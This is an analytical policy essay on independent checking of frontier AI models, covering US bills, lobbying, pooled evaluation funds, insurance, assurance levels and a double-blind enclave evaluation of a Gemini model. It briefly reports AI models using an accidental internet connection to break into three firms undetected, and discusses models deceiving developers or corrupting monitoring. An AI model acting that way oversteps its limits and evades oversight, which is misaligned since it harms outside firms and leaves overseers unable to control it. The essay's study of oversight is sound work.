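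Private organisations other than developers are also writing these laws. The California Senate's analysis, *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026), names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the FRONTIER Act partly because it would create a market for verification. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is an academic who developed the idea of private regulators that compete under a government licence. Their best evidence is an incident that Anthropic disclosed after the Hugging Face breach. A contractor had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models used the connection to break into three other firms. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time, and no law would have exposed them if Anthropic had kept quiet.

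Election money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI safety laws. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported the launch of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law similar to California's SB 53. OpenAI lists the RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, even though its president backs a fund that targeted the law's sponsor. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It is hard to show that this money changed any vote on audits, but a legislator who proposes a strict audit clause now has to expect well-funded opposition and perhaps well-funded support.

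### The argument about a country's lead

Companies and officials often object that checks would make the United States lose its lead over China. Lehane (2025) opened a submission to the White House science office by calling America's lead in AI an advantage. In July 2026 OpenAI cited that lead when it argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American innovation (Lehane, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's supporters make a similar case for uniform rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, one co-sponsor contrasts it with a fifty-state patchwork.

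The strongest argument for keeping American developers ahead of Chinese ones is about safety as well as national pride. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most capable model will eventually come from a company that American evaluators can't inspect. The world would have the same dangerous model a little later, with less outside checking. A lead also gives defenders time to repair their software before anyone can download a similar model. A country that is far ahead can take a month for testing that it might feel it had no time for if it were level with its rival.

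How much this counts against independent checks depends on how much they slow research. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its developers release three models a year, each after a four-week hold. If all research stopped during the holds, the country would lose 12 weeks a year, nearly half its lead. If only customers had to wait, research could continue at full speed. If staff also had to wait to use each new model, and each one made research 6 per cent faster, the holds would set research back about five days a year. Developers would still lose sales, but that mostly wouldn't affect the country's research lead.

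The national-lead argument is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but weak against the audits in Illinois or the FRONTIER Act, which involve no pause. The argument can also favour some checks. An auditor who finds that thieves could copy a model's weights helps protect the lead, because a stolen model would quickly close the gap.

OpenAI has cited competition to argue both for and against safety rules. In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) argued for mandatory safety rules because "The United States cannot win the AI era on capability alone". People also have to trust the technology enough to use it, and Lehane thinks strong safeguards would help build that trust. American voters seem willing to accept some delay. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent favoured mandatory independent safety standards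 even if AI development slowed.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

A developer can gain from a law that forces its rivals to be as careful as it is. In Choi and colleagues' example of two firms, where the first mover gets a 70 per cent share, neither firm will wait voluntarily, but both would vote for a law that made them wait. Their support for the law would be both sincere and self-interested, and the public would benefit too.

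A law can also replace rules that a company likes less. The FRONTIER Act is meant to override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor. If Congress passed it, Illinois's audits would probably never begin. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duty on developers. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as ArcaMax reported, but the introduced bill sets no end date. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would join a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking, and the resulting deal combined national verification with the loss of state powers.

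Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* opposes the override and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Illinois, by contrast, created confidential channels and protections for employees who raise concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The bill's omission could weaken the checks it introduces, because an embedded evaluator or IVO would learn less if employees were afraid to talk.

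Legal protection is another reward. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies get liability protection and relief from state safety rules in return for voluntarily letting a federal institute review their models, according to the Insurance Journal (2025). Lehane said then that "part of the incentive" should be avoiding "the state stuff". In April 2026 OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. To qualify, a company would have had to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. A careless developer could therefore have kept its protection, although ordinary negligence law is meant to make careless companies pay for the harm they cause.

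OpenAI's later support for the FRONTIER Act is harder to explain that way. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits but gives developers no similar protection. OpenAI would gain uniform rules that also bind its rivals, but it would have to give a verifier the right to see its records, which is a real concession compared with its 2025 proposal.

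Lehane gives another reason for the company's change of position, saying that OpenAI had declined to endorse some state bills but reconsidered after a recent jump in AI's capabilities. The Hugging Face breach also happened in between, so the change could reflect concern about safety, reputation or both. OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 is weak evidence for either motive, because the company announced it after both bills had passed the legislature, on the day Newsom signed SB 813. Endorsing a voluntary scheme at that point required OpenAI to give up very little.

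A company's support for a rule means more when the rule would be expensive for it, which makes Anthropic's June 2026 request more impressive. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block dangerous models, which went beyond anything then before Congress, and for fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted mandatory independent tests, and wanted Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, when new legal risks are especially unwelcome.

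### Who decides how much harm counts

A company can accept strong government powers over its models and still benefit from limiting when officials may use them. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic's draft bill would allow government action only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The harm would have to include at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. They object that this lets developers set the agenda for evaluators, and that most of the harm AI already does to people would not meet the threshold.

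Anthropic's policy framework, Anthropic (2026), recommends a definition in line with California's SB 53, so the company did not invent the numerical thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all the current American bills it compares use thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and they let officials designate smaller models as risky. American legislators may therefore have copied the threshold from one another as much as from any company's draft.

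Emergency powers need a high threshold because an official who could withdraw a product over minor harm could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. The threshold works less well as a guide to what evaluators should study, because both Illinois's act and the FRONTIER Act require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come close to $1 billion.

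The Illinois act requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, while the federal FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar case would probably have to be reported under the federal rule but not under Illinois's rule on loss of control. Illinois also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, which might include some of these cases.

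The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer could also become outdated. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The Commerce Department could raise that number but not lower it, even though better methods are reducing the computing needed to train an equally capable model. Anthropic's framework proposes a threshold ten times lower and says that a test of capabilities may eventually work better. If dangerous models can be trained with less computing, a developer could stay outside the act while building a model that would have been at the frontier when Congress wrote the law.

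### Government as an overseer

The federal government began testing models before Congress had settled the law on independent checking. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary reviews that gave the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, since a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best models may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

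In July Lehane noted that the government was testing models before its framework was complete, and expected a finished version by early August. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret would be reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But without the criteria and procedures, outsiders can't tell whether officials hold every company to the same standard, or whether a released model passed any test.

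A government meets several conditions for epistemic separation better than a private evaluator does. It doesn't need a developer's fees, it can choose its own questions, and the June episode showed that it can stop a release. But it may share the developer's interest in speed. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China will see a delay as harming the country as well as the company. Such a government has good reason to test carefully for theft and cyberattacks, which threaten its own security, and the framework Lehane describes concentrates on cyber risks. The government has less reason to hold back a leading American model because of its effects on, for example, children or workers.

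The United States had this problem before, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two jobs in the 1970s. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary for AI security would license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American business, would appoint that official and could issue or withdraw emergency orders without the official's agreement. The bill requires Congress's auditors to report yearly on whether IVOs are independent of the industry, but not on whether the department is.

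The emergency procedure would still be a large improvement on what happened in June. The secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. Only a final order would be published, with redactions, so the public might never read the provisional order in a case as short as Anthropic's.

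The procedure would also benefit developers. It would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect a company from an improvised withdrawal, unless officials gave a different reason. An IVO with strong evidence of a smaller danger could recommend changes and report its concerns to the developer and the department, but the department could not use the emergency power to keep the model off the market.

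## Ways to take selection, payment and timing out of developers' hands

Even under the FRONTIER Act, the most demanding of the American measures, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier and could release a model before the verifier reported on it. The table compares five designs that would give some of those decisions to someone else. "Open" marks a step a proposal leaves undecided.

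| Design | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who sets the clock | Who publishes | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's committee | Developers, through compulsory fees | The law, with an arbitrator for disputes | Evaluator proposes, oversight body approves | Evaluator, in a short public statement | Too few evaluators, or a fund close to the industry |
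| Regulatory market | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Licence rules | Open | Open | Developers shop for leniency |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, but the developer picks the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Developer, as a condition of cover | Insurer, if release without cover is illegal | Open | Insurers misprice the risk or don't look |
| Industry standards body | The body | Member companies | Membership rules | The body's rules | Open | Members dominate the board |
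| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Law or voluntary agreement | Government, if it can block a release | Government, usually sparingly | Politics and lack of staff |

### A pooled fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay fees into a common fund. A separate administrator, which neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run, would choose and pay the evaluators.

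To bid for a job, an evaluator would submit a plan stating the question it will investigate, the version of the system it will test, its methods, and the evidence and length of access it needs. A committee would reject technically weak or insecure bids before comparing the prices of the rest. The developer could object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The evaluator would be paid in stages as it completed the plan, and its fee wouldn't increase if the result was favourable or if it found more failures.

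These rules would remove much of the repeat-business problem. A developer would also gain less by withholding evidence, because an arbitrator would settle disputes over access and, if information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to judge. The developer and the body that licenses evaluators would get the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator checked, the overall result and its limits.

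The proposal does less to ensure that evaluators have enough time. The licensing body would judge whether the access an evaluator asks for is proportionate, but no rule guarantees a minimum. Kalkar and colleagues also model the funding on the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. Those fees came with review deadlines, which Carpenter and colleagues linked to later safety problems. A fund that promised developers a quick answer in return for their fees could lead to similar problems.

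Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Koivula and Tlaie suggested in 2025 that companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. Even the lower figure would pay for about ten audits at $1 million each. But they proposed that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund, and a company can stop paying into a voluntary fund after a report it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

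A single fund could also leave the same problems undetected at every developer if its committee always hired evaluators who think alike. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for new evaluators and for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet, including the fund's administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators.

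### Licensed verifiers in a regulatory market

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Governments would set the results that a regulator's clients must achieve, and could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fell short. Regulators would compete within those limits. LawAI gives the usual arguments for the idea, that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition keeps their standards current. It objects that developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers. Competition made New York's garages more lenient even though they had state licences.

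Much therefore depends on what a verifier earns by being strict. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to compare ways for a government to pay verifiers when it can't tell a careful one from a lazy one. A verifier first decides whether to spend an extra 1 unit per client on good tools. In the main example, a careful verifier catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies and a lazy one catches none. Companies see which kind of verifier they have before deciding how to behave.

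The table applies the model's formulas to a government payment of 1.2 units, when companies behave safely only if their verifier is careful.

| Payment from the government | Careful verifier's net earnings | Lazy verifier's net earnings |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every verifier | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| For every verifier, but withdrawn if an unsafe company gets past it | 0.2 | 0 |

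The bounty in the second row fails because careful verifiers deter the behaviour they would be paid to catch. So verifiers stop investing in good tools, and companies go back to cutting corners. Spending more on bounties doesn't help. The payment in the third row does produce real checking, provided it exceeds the extra cost of careful work.

Even then, some verifiers grow complacent once companies behave well. The effect is also weaker when the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, and the real frontier looks more like the 10-company market.

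The successful payment depends on the government learning which verifiers failed. If it learns of only some failures, a lazy verifier keeps the money whenever its failure goes undiscovered. If we extend the calculation, a payment of 1.2 units makes careful work pay only if the government discovers more than five in six of the unsafe companies that verifiers miss. A payment of 2.4 units would lower that threshold to about five in twelve. The FRONTIER Act's rule that a verifier can lose its licence for wrongly approving a model works similarly and has the same weakness when a dangerous model causes no accident.

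### Compulsory liability insurance

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a model may have to pay for accidents, whereas a verifier mainly risks its reputation and licence. The insurer could hire evaluators, demand access as a condition of cover, and refuse to insure a model that needed more testing. If the law banned release without cover, a refusal would stop the release.

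Insurers would first have to price the risk. They can price hurricanes using long weather records, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. If five developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, there would be a 95 per cent chance of ten years passing without one. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, the probability would still be 61 per cent. A decade without a disaster would therefore barely help an insurer choose between the two estimates, although the expected claims on $10 billion of cover would be $10 million a year under one and $100 million under the other.

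An insurer could try to learn more by inspecting the developer, but insurers in other markets have often not inspected their customers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. Legal risk can even give insurers a reason not to inspect. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an industry opinion piece, recounts a cyber insurance agency's lesson that an insurer may face a negligence claim if it scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it.

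Insurers would also want to cap what they pay. Several, including AIG, have already asked for official permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer pays at most $10 billion. A safety measure that halves the risk saves society $500 million a year on average but saves the insurer only $50 million. The insurer would insist on the measure if it cost $40 million, but not if it cost $200 million. In the middle case above, where a day's delay costs $42 million in revenue, the insurer's $50 million saving would justify just over one extra day of testing a year.

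Capped cover therefore restores the incentive to prevent accidents smaller than the cap, but only a fraction of the incentive to prevent catastrophes. It helps most when the developer is small. A company with $1 billion of assets has little reason to care about damage beyond that amount, but its insurer would care about the first $10 billion. For a very rich developer, compulsory cover could make matters worse, because it moves the first $10 billion of losses from a company that understands the model to an insurer that may not.

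AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests covering larger losses with catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors interest, and they can lose their money if a defined catastrophe happens. Regulators could require a minimum amount of these bonds before licensing a developer. The bonds would bring in more capital than insurers have, and their price would reflect how large investors think the risk is. But investors would face the same lack of data, and no bond could compensate people after a disaster that also wrecked the financial system.

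Insurers may also concentrate on protecting their clients in court with legal manoeuvres instead of spreading good safety practices. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI who works for an AI insurance start-up raises this possibility. Judging by their records so far, insurers seem more likely to exclude AI risks or price them than to reduce them.

### An industry standards body

Stockbrokers in the United States answer to FINRA, a private body that the industry funds and a government agency supervises. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body modeled on FINRA. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way such a body could work.

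Each member company would have a seat on the industry body's board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. The body could require members to have experts probe every model for weaknesses by attacking it before release. Companies would lend it safety researchers to help write the rules, and their fees would let it pay market salaries, which government agencies often can't do.

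Like a law, a common rule would let a company wait without losing customers to other members. The risk is that companies would write rules that suit themselves. If six companies each had a seat, the board would need seven independent directors to outvote them, and those directors would still rely on researchers on loan from the companies. Mark replies that every form of regulation risks capture, and that a formal process is better than the private lobbying that already happens. This is a fair defence of a body with an independent majority and a supervisor that can reject its rules. A body that lacked either would resemble the White House Accord, though with more staff, and the defence would be much less convincing.

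Rivals would also agree through the board on when to release their products, so the board would need antitrust protection, which the accord lacks.

### Direct government testing

If the law gives a government laboratory access to models and the power to hold back a release, the laboratory controls the timing of tests as well as their content. But its salaries are limited, its budget changes with the government, and it may have an interest in keeping the country's companies ahead. It may also tell the public little. Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on government assessments as uncommon, with Britain's AI Security Institute sharing the most.

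A state can hire experts, as the British institute has done. In January 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The institute's American counterpart had much less money.

Bova's model also compares private verifiers with a government that inspects companies itself. If both are equally good at catching unsafe behaviour, the government deters more of it. But it also slows companies down when the danger is too small to justify the delay, whereas private verifiers stop investing where their checks have no effect. On balance the private market does better in the model, mainly because the model assumes that officials don't know how dangerous a new technology is.

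That advantage shrinks as external harm grows, because Bova finds that excessive caution is then no longer an important concern. The result therefore supports private checks on ordinary chatbots more strongly than on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. In either case, the private market needs capable government monitors to find out which verifiers failed.

### Four levels of assurance

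Whoever chooses the evaluator must also decide how deep the check should go. Brundage and colleagues define four levels, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor uses | What the auditor could still miss | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an interface, some documents, the company's own statements | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that take great skill to draw out | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
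| 2. Moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, logs, interviews, repeats of company tests | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods for staff and more than one source of income |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Payment from someone other than the company |
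| 4. Very high | Continuous | Checks on the chips, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The top two levels might cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible in January 2026, but they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year if serious investment began soon. They intend the fourth for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side must assume the other will cheat if it can.

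The scheme requires outside payment only from the third level up, but a pooled fund could pay for a first-level check today because this requires no new technology. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse a particular payment model, though they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

A second-level audit takes months, so an auditor couldn't complete one in a four-week testing window before a launch. Between releases, the auditor could instead examine things that change slowly, such as security and decision-making, and then use the window to examine the new model. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar mix of regular deep reviews, extra checks after major changes and automatic monitoring.

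### A test that hid the questions from Google

Giving evaluators deeper access raises the risk of leaks for both sides. Thieves or rivals may get the developer's model weights, and evaluators reveal their test questions to the developer when they send them through its interface. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on the answers.

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners ran an evaluation meant to protect both sides. Brundage's institute, AVERI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons, which had never shown them to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

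Both tests used a *secure enclave*, a set of chips that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers the questions and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
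3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of its software, to check that it is running the program they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test so that each can write compatible code.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. It may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A separate program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
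7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the model's answers, which AVERI's staff decrypted and graded themselves. OpenMined is the nonprofit that wrote the PySyft software. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only an old public model and five sample questions, so this was the first time two organisations had relied on the method to protect real secrets.

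The protection had gaps. Google's model used proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of this code or confirm that the code used only approved operations. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to check it, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave normally protects a customer from the cloud company, assuming that the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire. Here the cloud company was also the developer being tested. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but an evaluator that distrusted Google would want a different host.

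Of the six conditions for epistemic separation, the pilot did best on methods. AVERI could use questions that Google had no chance to influence or prepare for, which also reduced one shared blind spot, the use of the developer's own test set. The pilot did well on payment too, but not because of the hardware. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work.

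The other conditions depended on Google, which chose to take part and can decline next time. The enclave let AVERI test a model but didn't give it access to the company's records, incidents or training. Google received a confidential report and the public received no safety score, so the pilot didn't show that an evaluator could publish a bad result. The pilot also didn't address testing windows, because the model had been on general sale for about a year.

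AVERI also had to trust that Google had loaded the same weights its customers use. An auditor at Brundage and colleagues' second level would check this by comparing statistical patterns in outputs from the loaded model and the one customers use.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and government bodies, where the questions may be dangerous or secret. It could also suit a pooled fund, which could then use the same secret questions on every developer. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, and put the extra computing for encryption at less than 5 per cent. The largest models would also need many linked enclaves, while this test used only one AI chip.

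### One release under two systems

An invented example shows what a pooled fund and a minimum testing window might each contribute. A developer wants to release a model with a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, which would do $10 billion of damage if it reached the public.

When a developer pays for its own evaluation, it hires the evaluator and gives three people two weeks to look for flaws while it prepares the launch. They would catch 40 per cent of serious flaws. The developer disputes or plays down some findings and fixes only half of the flaws they report.

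Under the alternative, the fund assigns a team of twelve, and the law forbids release until the team has had six weeks with the model. The team would catch 80 per cent of flaws, and a regulator that sees the full report makes the developer fix every flaw the team catches. The two middle rows of the table each change only one part of the system.

| Who assigns the evaluator | Testing window | Flaws found | Found flaws that the developer fixes | Chance of releasing a flawed model | Expected damage |
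|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 weeks | 40% | Half | 16% | $1.6bn |
| Developer | 6 weeks | 80% | Half | 12% | $1.2bn |
| Fund | 2 weeks | 40% | All | 12% | $1.2bn |
| Fund | 6 weeks | 80% | All | 4% | $0.4bn |

The full change avoids $1.2 billion of expected damage. Its largest cost is the delay. Suppose customers and the developer together lose $600 million of benefits over the four extra weeks. Leaks also become more likely, because more people see confidential material. If the chance of a leak that does $5 billion of harm rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent, the expected cost is another $40 million. Raising the evaluator's fee from $500,000 to $2 million adds only $1.5 million. The net benefit to society is then about $560 million. But if the flaw would do less than about $5.3 billion of damage, the old system would have been better.

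The order of the reforms also matters. While the developer controls the process, four more weeks of testing cost $600 million and prevent $400 million of damage. Once the fund and the regulator are in place, the same four weeks prevent $800 million of damage. Moving control to them without lengthening the test prevents $400 million of damage, and the only delay is the time needed for repairs.

In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a four-week delay cost the developer $1.19 billion in revenue, including $0.67 billion from existing customers who left for rivals. If every rival also had to wait, most of the loss from departing customers should disappear, though foreign companies outside the law could still take some of them.

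Staff might be a tighter limit than money. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading company's releases. At that rate, five developers would release 30 models a year. If testing each model on one subject, such as hacking, took twelve people six weeks, the 30 models would need 2,160 person-weeks a year, and testing them on six subjects would need almost 13,000. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised evaluators and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. If there are 300 and each works 45 weeks a year, these tests would take up 96 per cent of their time and leave almost none for developing better tests. Hiring from the developers would add staff but make the evaluators less independent of them.

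A shortage would force developers to queue, so a six-week minimum window could become a three-month wait. The fund could shorten the queue by exempting minor updates, but developers would then have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update. They could also submit an unfinished version to start the window early. To prevent this, the window would have to start only when the evaluators had working access to a nearly final model, pause whenever that access failed, and restart after a major change. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which changes are major.
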